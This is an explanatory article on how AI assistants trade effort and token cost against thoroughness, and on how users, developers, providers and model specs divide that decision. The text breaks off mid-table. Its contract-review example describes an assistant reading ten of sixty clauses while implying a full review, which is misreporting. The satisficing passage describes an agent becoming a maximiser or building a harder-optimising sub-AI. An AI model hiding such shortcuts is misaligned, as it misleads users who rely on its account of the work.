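# How AI assistants should weigh effort and cost against thoroughness, and who decides

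## What an assistant spends and what more effort buys

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft documents, write software and, increasingly, carry out long jobs on their own. Each runs on a language model, a program that reads and writes text in small chunks called tokens. A token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to the *Pricing* page of Anthropic, which makes Claude. A model can nearly always generate more tokens before it answers, to reason further, search again or test its work a second time. Engineers use the term "test-time compute" for the computing power a model uses to answer, to distinguish it from the computing power used to train the model.

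Effort here means all the work an assistant does on a task, including reasoning, using tools, checking and writing the reply. More effort often produces better work, but it also costs money and takes time, and the gain usually shrinks as effort increases. So an assistant has to stop before it has done everything it could. The provider that trains or serves the model, the developer who builds a product on it and the user who wants the job done all have an interest in where it stops.

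### One coding request from start to finish

An assistant's spending is clearest in coding, because researchers have logged it step by step. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents, meaning assistants that work through many steps with tools. The agents tried to fix 500 real software faults, four times each. In one run that the researchers followed closely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 31 rounds repairing a fault in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. In each round the model wrote something, usually including a tool call (an instruction to open a file or run a program, for example), and the result came back as text for the next round.

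The first round was spent on planning, and most of its cost was output. Many current models plan using reasoning tokens, which they generate while working through a problem and which the user often never sees. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hides the raw reasoning but bills it as output. It says models usually generate between a few hundred and tens of thousands of these tokens. A model generates output one token at a time, so longer reasoning also means a longer wait.

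By round 10 the agent was reading a test file and writing a script to reproduce the bug. In rounds 23 and 28 it ran tests. Calls like these take few tokens to issue. Most of the tokens come from the results, because the model has to read the contents of the file or the output of the test run as new input. In round 31 the agent wrote a closing summary for the user, which again used output tokens.

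The biggest expense is text the model rereads. A model retains nothing between rounds, so the software around it sends the whole conversation back every time. If each of 31 rounds adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation ends up 62,000 tokens long, but the model has read 992,000 in total. Providers reduce this expense through caching, which stores the processed form of text the model has already read so that they can charge much less to reuse it. On Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens of fresh input, $5 to write a million tokens into the cache and $0.20 to read them back. At those rates, the input in this example costs about $4 without caching and about 50 cents with it. Bai and colleagues found that, even with the discount, re-read text was the largest cost in every phase of their coding agents' work. The agents used on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary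 chat about code.

*Tokenomics* (2026), which studied teams of agents building software, found a less lopsided split of 54% input, 24% output and 22% reasoning. Most of the expense came from refining and verifying code, not from writing the first version. Trimming the input doesn't always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38% of the text that tools returned raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing.

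A single session can cost little. In Anthropic's example, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens and costs 70.5 cents, or 52.5 cents if most of the input comes from the cache. Tools may add fees. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, as does OpenAI in its *Flagship models* price list, and both also bill for the text that the search brings in. The search itself costs one cent, but a research paper it turns up may run to 125,000 tokens, which cost 50 cents as input on Opus 5.5.

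The price also depends on how quickly the user needs the work. A million output tokens from Opus 5.5 cost $20 at normal speed, $40 in Anthropic's fast mode and $10 for customers who let the company process the work later in batches. An assistant also takes up the user's attention. A long plan or a summary of forty changes takes time to read, and a wrong fix takes even more time because somebody has to discover that it is wrong.

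### Who pays

Developers usually pay by the token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic charges the same for Claude Fable 5.1. For its coding agent Codex, OpenAI charges the same rate per token at all of a model's reasoning levels unless it states otherwise, so extra effort raises the bill by using more tokens. Developers pay for failed runs too, and can hardly predict the total. Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same task differed by as much as 30-fold, although the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. When asked to forecast their own token use, the models guessed too low, and their forecasts correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best).

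Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan?* describes a flat subscription at $20 a month in the United States, with one usage limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly. Long messages, attached files and some models and features use up the allowance faster. Within the limits, a more thorough answer costs the subscriber no extra money, but it leaves less allowance for the next question, and Anthropic pays for the computing. A subscriber who reaches a limit can wait or switch to credits. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that credits are charged at the same per-token rates developers pay, up to a monthly cap the subscriber can set. OpenAI has a similar scheme for Codex and some other features. Flat prices suit products whose customers each use a fairly predictable amount, but Bai and colleagues argue that agents don't meet this condition, since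 even a simple problem can consume a large number of tokens.

On a free plan the provider pays, perhaps with help from advertisers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, people can send as many ordinary text messages as they like, provided they don't trigger its protections against misuse. The company caps image creation and some other tools separately, and it shows advertisements to users in some countries. *Introducing ChatGPT Go* presented advertising as a way to keep ChatGPT widely accessible. The three arrangements give providers different incentives. A provider that bills by the token earns more from a longer answer, but on a free plan or within a subscription's limits, a longer answer adds to its costs.

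### What an effort setting controls

Providers let developers, and in some products users, choose roughly how much work a model does. Anthropic's *Effort* documentation lists five levels for its current models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The setting applies to every token in the response, including reasoning, tool calls and visible text. At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one, and start work without explaining a plan first. At higher levels, it may make more calls and write fuller summaries of what it changed. Lower effort can make the work less thorough. Anthropic warns that its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check when it runs at low effort with long agent instructions.

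Anthropic describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still reasons about hard enough problems, but less than it would at a higher level. A developer who wants a hard limit sets a different parameter, which caps the total tokens used for the reasoning and reply. A model at low effort does a smaller job but still finishes it, while a cap can cut the job off partway through. OpenAI offers a similar cap and warns that a model may reach it while still reasoning, in which case the customer pays but receives no visible answer.

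According to OpenAI's documentation, its effort setting guides how much the model reasons. The levels are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though each model supports only some of them. OpenAI suggests none for voice and simple classification, where delay matters most, and high for complex debugging. It advises customers to use xhigh only if their tests show a benefit that justifies the cost. A separate "pro" mode has the model do more work on an answer at any given level. Codex also offers an Ultra option, which uses maximum reasoning and may bring in additional agents, according to OpenAI's *Codex rate card*.

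The same effort level can produce different amounts of reasoning on different models. Anthropic recalibrated the levels between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the default level also varies by model. The setting is nominally supposed to affect reply length too, but on Claude Fable 5.2 it barely does. Anthropic says that most of that model's gain in capability is reached at high, and that max often improves only slightly on xhigh while costing more and taking longer.

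### The performance-cost curve

In a July 2026 note, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, formally described the curve relating an agent's spending to its score on a task. It writes *s*(*x*) for the score the agent reaches by spending *x*, which may be money, tokens or time. Ideally *x* includes all spending, such as the price of running an experiment the agent has ordered. The curve can also be read in reverse to find the spending needed to reach a chosen score.

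Some curves plateau: the score climbs at first and then stays flat whatever the agent spends. Others show roughly log-linear returns, where each multiplication of the spending adds the same number of points:

*s*(*x*) = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *x*

If *b* is 10, raising spending from $1 to $10 adds ten points, and adding another ten means raising it to $100. The score can keep rising indefinitely, but once the agent has spent twice as much, an extra dollar adds only about half as many points. METR also mentions power laws, in which a given percentage increase in spending always raises the score by a fixed percentage, and acknowledges that some tasks may follow no regular pattern.

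METR notes that when a score is a probability of success, moving from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than moving from 40% to 45%. If a job has 20 steps that must all go right, it succeeds about 36% of the time at 95% per step and always at 100%, but practically never at 40% or 45%. Even on a single step, people can stop checking an assistant that is never wrong, but they have to check one that is right 45% of the time just as closely as one that is right 40% of the time. METR suggests counting "nines" of reliability, −log₁₀(1 − *p*), which gives 1 for 90%, 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%. On a task that needs this sort of reliability, extra effort may be most worthwhile near the top of the curve, where the score seems to level off.

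The shape of these curves in practice depends heavily on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave six models far larger token budgets than testers normally allow (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The models could submit answers repeatedly, and whenever the conversation grew too long, a summary replaced the older part. The table shows the average gain on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) between the top of the usual budget range and the new limit. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget, because the ranges differ so much.

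| Benchmark | Kind of task | Token budget, from and to | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
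| HealthBench (hard set) | Clinical questions | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

HealthBench shows the clearest plateau, with all six models levelling off within the usual 16,000 tokens and gaining almost nothing from 600 times as many. Raw gains on TerminalBench were also small, but its token budget rose by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. Its estimated gain per tenfold increase is rough because it extrapolates from that small range. The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems.

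These curves overstate the benefit of extra effort. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved once any correct answer appears, even if the model later abandons it, so the curves cannot fall. On HealthBench, models did abandon good answers for worse ones, and a user who receives only the last answer would have got the worse one. In half of the runs, the model also received feedback on each submission, either a score or whether it was right. In everyday use there is often nobody to give such feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it.

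The case for spending more looks weaker still in logs of ordinary runs. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each coding task by cost and found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then stopped rising. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) studied agents repairing faults spread over several places in a program. Failed repairs by Gemini-cli used more than five times as much input as its successful ones, while those by Qwen Code and Codex used 44% and 33% more. High spending is therefore poor evidence of careful work, but these findings don't prove that a bigger budget does harm. A run may be expensive because it has already gone wrong, and nobody assigned these runs their level of spending.

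### What a success costs

A curve still leaves open how to compare a cheap method that often fails with a dearer one that seldom does. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed a simple measure: the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. With a chance *R* on each independent attempt, it takes 1/*R* attempts on average to get a correct answer. If each attempt costs *C*, the expected bill is

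*v* = *C* / *R*

An attempt that costs $2 and works half the time costs an average of $4 per success. One that costs $3 and works 90% of the time averages $3.33, so it is cheaper per success even though each attempt costs more. The $2 attempt would have to work 60% of the time to match it. If an attempt has no chance of working, its cost per success is infinite, however many times it is retried.

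The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that checking an answer costs nothing. Neither is true in general. A 50% success rate across many problems may mean that the model always solves half of them and never solves the rest, in which case retrying is useless. Erol and colleagues avoid this by estimating the chance of success separately for each problem. Checking also adds to the cost. If a person spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the two methods above cost $14 and $8.89 per success, and the gap between them grows from 67 cents to more than $5.

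More effort per attempt does not always give a better result on this measure. Erol and colleagues tested two common ways of spending more, taking a majority vote over several answers and having the model revise its own, on models released up to early 2025. Both rarely improved accuracy enough to cover their cost. They also count a qualified human as an option, priced at the expert's fee, so the expert is the cheapest way to get a correct answer when no model can solve the problem.

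## When an assistant should do less than it could

Cost per success is useful only when somebody can tell success from failure. People often turn to an assistant because they can't do a job themselves, and then they usually can't check the result either. A tenant who asks whether a lease allows early termination may get the same confidently worded answer whether the assistant read the whole lease or stopped at the first clause that looked relevant.

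### The case for full effort

The best reason to think an assistant should never save effort is that its errors can stay hidden. The user notices a quick reply or a small bill straight away, but may not notice a mistake for a year. A tenant whose assistant skipped a search may lose nothing until they try to leave, and by then nobody is likely to trace the loss back to the skipped search. A company that judges effort by its monthly bill and user ratings will therefore tend to set it too low.

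Computing is also cheap compared with human time. If a lawyer costs $300 an hour, a second check that costs 50 cents pays for itself if it saves the lawyer six seconds. It is also worth running if it catches more than one $10,000 mistake per 20,000 contracts.

It is also unclear whether an assistant can tell when stopping is safe. The coding agents that Bai and colleagues studied were poor at predicting their own token use. If a model can't predict how much work a task needs, it may not know what it would miss by stopping early.

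### The case for proportionate effort

On tasks with log-linear returns, ten times the effort always adds a few more points to the score, so an assistant that literally did everything it could would never deliver anything. Anyone who defends full effort must therefore mean a high standard, and the disagreement is about how high it should be.

Waiting inconveniences the person the assistant is helping. Someone with four minutes to catch a train can't use a perfect answer that takes ten. Money matters too, at least when there are many requests. An extra five cents on one request is trivial, but a developer who handles a million requests a day would pay an extra $50,000 a day, money that could otherwise be spent on the few hard requests.

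A long report can also make the answer hard to find. At 240 words a minute, 3,000 words take over twelve minutes to read, which is about $60 of the lawyer's time. The high price of human time is a reason for both more checking and a shorter reply. An assistant can work at length and write briefly, but the user still has to wait. Extra work also doesn't always improve the result. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, some models replaced good clinical answers with worse ones.

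So a helpful assistant may limit its effort, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, also asks for work that is thorough but efficient. The arguments for full effort still matter a great deal when a mistake would be serious, hard to undo and invisible to the user, as with a medicine dose. Mistakes in the first draft of a birthday speech are minor, and the user will see them and can ask for another draft.

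### Satisficing and unwanted reach

The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave a general explanation of why sensible people stop early. According to Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon*, he argued that information about alternatives is costly to get and that many consequences can't be known anyway, so people "satisfice" instead of maximising. The term usually means settling for an option that meets an acceptable standard, as a house seller might by taking the first offer above a reserve price.

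Simon's reason for stopping was the effort that continuing would take. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, became interested in satisficing because they feared what a powerful system might do if it never stopped. *Soft optimizer*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. The ideal system paints the car and stops, which the entry calls "mild optimization", rather than taking extreme measures to gain a tiny improvement in its score.

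Capping the score doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It can still never be certain that the first car is pink. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success has a higher expected score than one with a 0.999 chance, so the AI could keep using resources to raise the chance. A designer could instead tell it to accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance. That rule lets the AI stop, but it also lets the AI choose a plan with a 0.99999999 chance, however extreme the plan is.

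Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, further objected that an agent that can rewrite itself may find that the easiest way to reach its target is to become a maximiser, because a maximiser's choices yield at least as much expected value as a satisficer's. In a reader's example that Armstrong cited in the post, an agent content with an expected nine paperclips enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight. If it wins, it can accept nine or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, below its target. A maximiser would hold out for ten, so it expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9. The satisficer can therefore reach its target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

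Other readers replied that an agent has no reason to change if it already expects to meet its target, and that an agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would gain nothing from making a tenth. Armstrong answered that the second agent is a maximiser with a capped score, which brings back the problem of the pink car. He accepted that much of the dispute was about definitions.

Later designs try to build the restraint in. A quantilizer takes a baseline set of possible actions, ranks them by expected result and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. This avoids seeking the single best action, but may fall short when good outcomes are very rare in the baseline. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a range of acceptable results instead of a score to maximize, such as buying ten pieces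 of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. At each step, the algorithm calculates what range of results the remaining steps must achieve for the expected total to be acceptable. Many courses of action usually qualify, and the agent can choose the more cautious ones. However, the guarantee covers only the average, which would still be ten pieces if the agent bought none half the time and twenty the other half. The method also needs a complete model of the agent's surroundings, in which no situation recurs.

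This reasoning is about idealised agents, and it gives only weak support for saving tokens, because an action that takes little effort can still have large effects. An assistant can delete a folder with one short command. Reading the folder first takes more effort, but it changes nothing and may prevent a harmful deletion. *soft optimizer* warns that a lazy but advanced system might build a second AI that optimises harder to do its work, because that was easier. The literature does support giving an assistant a limited goal and telling it to stop once it has met that goal. An assistant asked to fix one bug shouldn't reorganise the program to make itself slightly more certain of the fix, but it should still test the fix properly.

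### Energy and other costs to outsiders

More effort also uses more electricity, and some of the burden falls on people who neither use the assistant nor pay for it. An ordinary question uses very little. Microsoft's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours (Wh) per question for a large, well-run service. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. An average American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%.

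Agents use far more energy, though estimates vary widely. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the energy per token from figures for a typical query and applied it to logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made a similar estimate from eight weeks of personal logs in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), which also reports Couch's result.

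| Source | Unit of use | Estimate | Size of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Energy use of AI inference* | One query | 0.31 Wh (middle half of the range: 0.16 to 0.60) | Ordinary question |
| Ostrovsky | One free chatbot message | 0.6 Wh | 100-word prompt |
| Couch | Median Claude Code session | 41 Wh | 24 model calls, 592,000 tokens |
| Skeptical Science | Median Claude Code session | 600 Wh (250 to 1,200) | Over 100 calls, about 10 million tokens |

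Most of the gap between the two session estimates comes from the size of the jobs. Hausfather was running large data analyses, often with several agents at once, and is not a typical user. The conversion from tokens to energy is also uncertain, because Anthropic publishes no figures for it. About 96% of Hausfather's tokens were cached text that the model reread, and the central estimate assumes that rereading a token takes a tenth of the energy of processing a new one.

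Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Elsewhere the IEA puts this at 1.5% of world electricity demand. It expected data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, and its later *World Energy Outlook* raised this to roughly 1,000 TWh, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The same outlook forecasts that data centres' carbon dioxide emissions will rise by 70% by 2030, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). These figures cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work.

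By a rough calculation, a billion ordinary queries a day, at 0.31 Wh each, use about 0.11 TWh a year. A billion agent sessions a day would use 15 TWh a year at Couch's figure and 219 TWh at Hausfather's, nearly half of what all data centres used in 2025. Nobody knows how many agent sessions there are, but the comparison shows that long jobs matter much more for energy use than chat does. The IEA estimates that simple AI queries would use less than 4 TWh a year even if they replaced every conventional web search.

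An assistant has little reason to do less for its user to spare everyone else, because the climate damage from a single session is small next to the session's price. At the average American carbon intensity that Hausfather used, a 600 Wh session emits about 205 grams of carbon dioxide. A carbon price of $100 a tonne would add two cents, while rereading 9.6 million cached tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 would alone cost about $1.90. If electricity prices included those two cents, hardly anybody would choose a less careful answer to avoid them.

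An assistant is also badly placed to do the weighing. It generally doesn't know which data centre is running it or how the electricity is generated. Hausfather estimates that largely clean electricity would cut the footprint of the same work by about 90%, but an assistant can't change its power source by skipping a check. Some of the harm is local. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near a data centre after its owner, xAI, installed gas turbines. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, a market monitor attributed up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale electricity prices to data centre construction, though some observers blame faulty demand forecasts. Pollution rules and electricity tariffs can address such problems directly. The IEA says it is up to policymakers how the costs of the electricity system are shared.

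The main objection is that many governments haven't set such prices or rules, and the harm continues in the meantime. That is a good reason for providers to buy cleaner power and choose energy-saving defaults, since one default affects millions of sessions. It is a weaker reason for an assistant to quietly give one user a worse answer for the sake of people elsewhere, especially as that user may already be paying a carbon price. An assistant can reasonably avoid work that helps nobody, such as Hausfather's example of running five agents in parallel to settle a bar bet. Smaller models, which use perhaps a fifth to a seventh of the energy per token, can often handle simple jobs just as well.

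### Economising openly

Saving effort becomes deceptive when an assistant hides it. Sandbagging means deliberately giving less than one's best while implying otherwise. Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules this out. If Claude decides to help with all or part of a task, it should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Claude need not explain why it is declining part of a task, but it should make clear that it isn't helping with that part.

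The rule is more workable if the best help is understood to take account of the user's time and money already. An assistant then needn't mention every search it didn't run, but it should speak up when the user would otherwise believe it had done more than it did and might act on that belief. A strict reading would require the assistant to admit a shortcoming with almost every answer, since nearly any answer could be a little better.

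Suppose a small business owner asks an assistant whether a supply contract is safe to sign. The contract has 60 clauses and 12,000 words. The assistant reads ten clauses on payment, liability and termination, and finds two problems.

In the dishonest version, the assistant replies that it has reviewed the contract and found two problems, both easy to fix. It did review part of the contract, and the problems are real. But the owner will assume that the 50 clauses it didn't read are fine, fix the two problems and sign. If each unread clause has an independent 2% chance of containing a serious problem, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. At 0.5% per clause, it is 22%. Adding that the reply is "not legal advice" doesn't help, because the owner would expect the same disclaimer on a complete review. The owner can't tell from the reply that the assistant skipped clauses,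 although someone with access to the logs might be able to.

In the honest version, the assistant first tells the owner which ten of the 60 clauses it read. It describes the two problems, says that it hasn't read the other clauses, including those on exclusivity and automatic renewal, and advises the owner not to sign until somebody has. This adds two or three sentences, which belong at the top so that the owner sees them before the list of corrections.

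The honest report complies with Anthropic's rule, but stopping at ten clauses was probably still a bad decision. The owner asked about the whole contract, and a mistake could cost thousands. The 50 unread clauses are about 13,000 tokens, or roughly five cents of input on Claude Opus 5.5. Ten clauses would have been enough if the owner had asked only about liability, or had two minutes before a call and wanted the worst problems first. Because the honest report identifies what is missing, the owner can ask for a review of the other 50 clauses or take them to a lawyer, even if the product's developer had set a low limit on effort without telling the owner.

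## Who decides: the user, the developer, the provider or the model

The business owner in the contract example will decide whether to sign based partly on work done under an effort limit that somebody else may have chosen. The user, the developer, the provider and the model can all influence how much work an assistant does, but none of them has all the information needed to choose well.

### What each party knows

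The user has the strongest claim to decide, because the user lives with the result. When an assistant reviews a contract, for example, only the user knows whether the contract is worth $500 or $500,000 and whether a lawyer will read it afterwards. But users rarely know how much extra effort would improve the answer. A user choosing between low, medium and high effort can't tell whether high would find another bad clause or just take longer. Users also learn little from experience, since they see only the answer they got.

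A developer often pays the bill and knows what the product is for. The maker of a contract-review tool, unlike any single user, can run 200 old contracts through it at each effort level, compare the results with what lawyers found, and see where more effort stops being worth the money. But the developer pays for the extra reading while customers bear the cost of a missed clause, so a developer may skip a five-cent check that would have saved customers $20 on average.

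The provider has the most data. It can measure how quality rises with spending on many kinds of task, and when computing is scarce, it has to decide whose requests get how much. It also sets defaults for people who never change the settings. Its changes to these settings can go wrong. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 10 January 2026 the company lowered the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update mistakenly reduced the Extended setting, so people who had asked for longer reasoning got less of it than before until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

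Only the model is present when a job turns out to be harder than expected. It may find that clause 41 refers to a schedule nobody attached, which no developer could have foreseen when choosing a setting. But it may misjudge how much work is left, and if it misses a problem, it won't know to keep looking. It may also lack the authority to decide. OpenAI's latest rules, quoted by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warn against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model comes close to doing this when it decides for itself how much checking the owner would pay for.

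### How the published rules divide authority

The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025 gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them. System rules, which OpenAI can vary between products, rank next, followed by the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally guidelines, which the model may set aside if the context suggests it should. So if the developer of the contract tool tells the model to read at most ten clauses and the user asks for all 60, the model should normally follow the developer. Only OpenAI or the developer can set a hard cap on tokens in the message format that the Spec describes.

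OpenAI gives developers this freedom because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. The argument works for restrictions that users notice. A recipe assistant that won't discuss sport may lose users, but people won't leave a tool that skims their contracts if they don't know it's skimming.

For longer jobs, the Spec requires an agreed "scope of autonomy". OpenAI introduced the idea in September 2025 and compared the assistant to a consultant working under a scope of work. The scope sets which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business trip to London, and before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline.

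OpenAI recommends keeping the scope in a semi-structured record, with fields such as max_cost and latest_time, so that the platform can enforce it and later audit it. Every scope needs a shutdown timer, and any sub-agents must stay within the same scope. The assistant may not exceed it, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish the task within the scope, or if a wider scope would substantially improve the results, it should tell the user and ask for approval. An assistant with a budget for ten clauses would therefore have to report that the other 50 need a larger budget.

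A lot depends on the word "substantially". OpenAI also warns that constant requests for confirmation can teach users to approve everything automatically, so the assistant can't ask about every small improvement. It has to estimate how much further work would improve the result, and models may get such estimates wrong.

OpenAI's Spec lists generating tokens as a side effect, alongside deleting files and sending emails, because even that may use up the user's time and money. The assistant should keep its actions in proportion to the objective. When it doesn't know how the user would trade cost and speed against quality, it should ask the user when practical, and otherwise make an assumption that would be acceptable in any plausible case.

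OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version on 29 October 2026. That version reorganises the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

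Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. One difference that matters for effort is that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may change little in practice. It seems right for tokens, since users should be able to let the assistant use as many as a task takes. The case is weaker for deleting files, which the same principle covered. The new version also bars the model from getting around restrictions by delegating, which would rule out passing work to a sub-agent to escape a budget.

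The 2025 version also forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI. If a free-plan user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the assistant should point out that the free plan may be enough. In a March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI describes this as a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A model that padded its reasoning to raise the bill would break the rule. But the rule governs the model's goals, while OpenAI sets the prices and defaults and does the training. A model can be wasteful without pursuing revenue if its training happened to reward length. OpenAI can also send system messages that developers don't see, and the model has to follow those too.

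Anthropic calls developers operators. In its constitution, it asks Claude to treat an operator's instructions like those of a relatively trusted employer, and a user's like those of a relatively trusted member of the public. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should also always be willing to tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. On a natural reading, an operator may pay for a review of only ten clauses but may not have Claude present it as a full review.

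Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which *THE Journal* reported in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must fail the task rather than work around a rule, so an agent that reached its spending limit would have to stop, even if the job was unfinished. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

### Credence goods and the effect of the price

Economists have studied a similar problem with doctors and mechanics. A credence good is a service whose buyer can't tell, even afterwards, how much of it was necessary. A driver whose car runs again doesn't know whether it needed a new gearbox or only a new seal. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe how a seller who both diagnoses the problem and sells the remedy may do more than the customer needs, do too little, or charge for work that was never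 done.

AI assistance fits this description. In some cases the user is worse off than the driver, who finds out straight away whether the car starts. The tenant, for example, doesn't find out straight away that the lease was misread.

How a provider charges determines whether it is tempted to give longer or shorter answers. Suppose a short answer costs the provider 25 cents to generate and a long one costs $1.

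| Pricing | Profit on the short answer | Profit on the long answer | What the provider gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token, 25% above cost | 6.25 cents | 25 cents | Doing too much |
| Flat fee of $1.25 an answer | $1.00 | 25 cents | Doing too little |
| Cost plus a fixed 10 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents | Neither |

The last row illustrates Dulleck and Kerschbamer's result that a seller has no reason to recommend the wrong treatment if it earns the same markup on every treatment and customers can verify which one they received. An AI provider could charge this way only if customers trusted its account of its costs, and providers generally keep their costs private.

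Competition and reputation limit both temptations. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts the company's announcements, shows OpenAI promoting GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to developers in November 2026 partly for generating fewer output tokens than their predecessors. Developers see their bills and can compare them, so a provider that bills by the token still has a reason to use fewer tokens.

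Providers also seem to face the opposite pressure when answers bring in no extra money. In October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise in ChatGPT for signed-out users and those on the Free and Go plans. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it changed only the model they fall back to after reaching their limits, according to Releasebot. This would be consistent with saving money on the users who pay least. But the update was also meant to make answers less flattering, and shorter, less flattering answers may simply be better. Users may likewise have preferred the faster GPT-5.2. An outsider would need to compare the quality of answers before and after each change to tell whether the company was cutting waste or giving users worse answers.

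Showing customers what they got may not help as much as the theory suggests. In laboratory markets for credence goods, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) found that making sellers liable for insufficient treatment had a large effect, while letting buyers verify the treatment had little. If AI markets behave similarly, a provider that had to refund failed jobs would be under more pressure to do enough work than one that only displayed its token counts.

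### A model of the market for effort

Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, analyse what happens when competing providers choose how much computing to use and charge for it. In their model, several providers compete to serve one kind of task. Each picks a level of computing, θ. A higher level gives better answers on average, but it costs more to run and the provider charges more for it. With quality *q*, price *p* and cost *c* all in dollars,

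value to the user = *q* − *p*

provider's profit per answer = *p* − *c*

The two sides together gain *q* − *c*, because the price only moves money between them. An assumption of the model is that profit per answer rises with θ, as it does when a provider adds a percentage margin to its costs.

A perfectly rational user picks whichever provider offers the most value, so the strongest provider only has to beat the best offer any rival could make. As long as it stays ahead, it can keep raising θ and earning more, even if users would be better off with a lower θ. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that every stable outcome with rational users has this form. They also show that providers will reach a stable outcome if they keep making profitable changes one at a time. The same result holds if users choose less reliably but are still rational enough.

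Both providers in their example have a 25% margin, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents. The amounts below are rounded, and profit is what a provider earns if the user chooses it.

| Provider and level | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Value to the user | Profit | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| Provider 1, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
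| Provider 2, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 | $0.50 |
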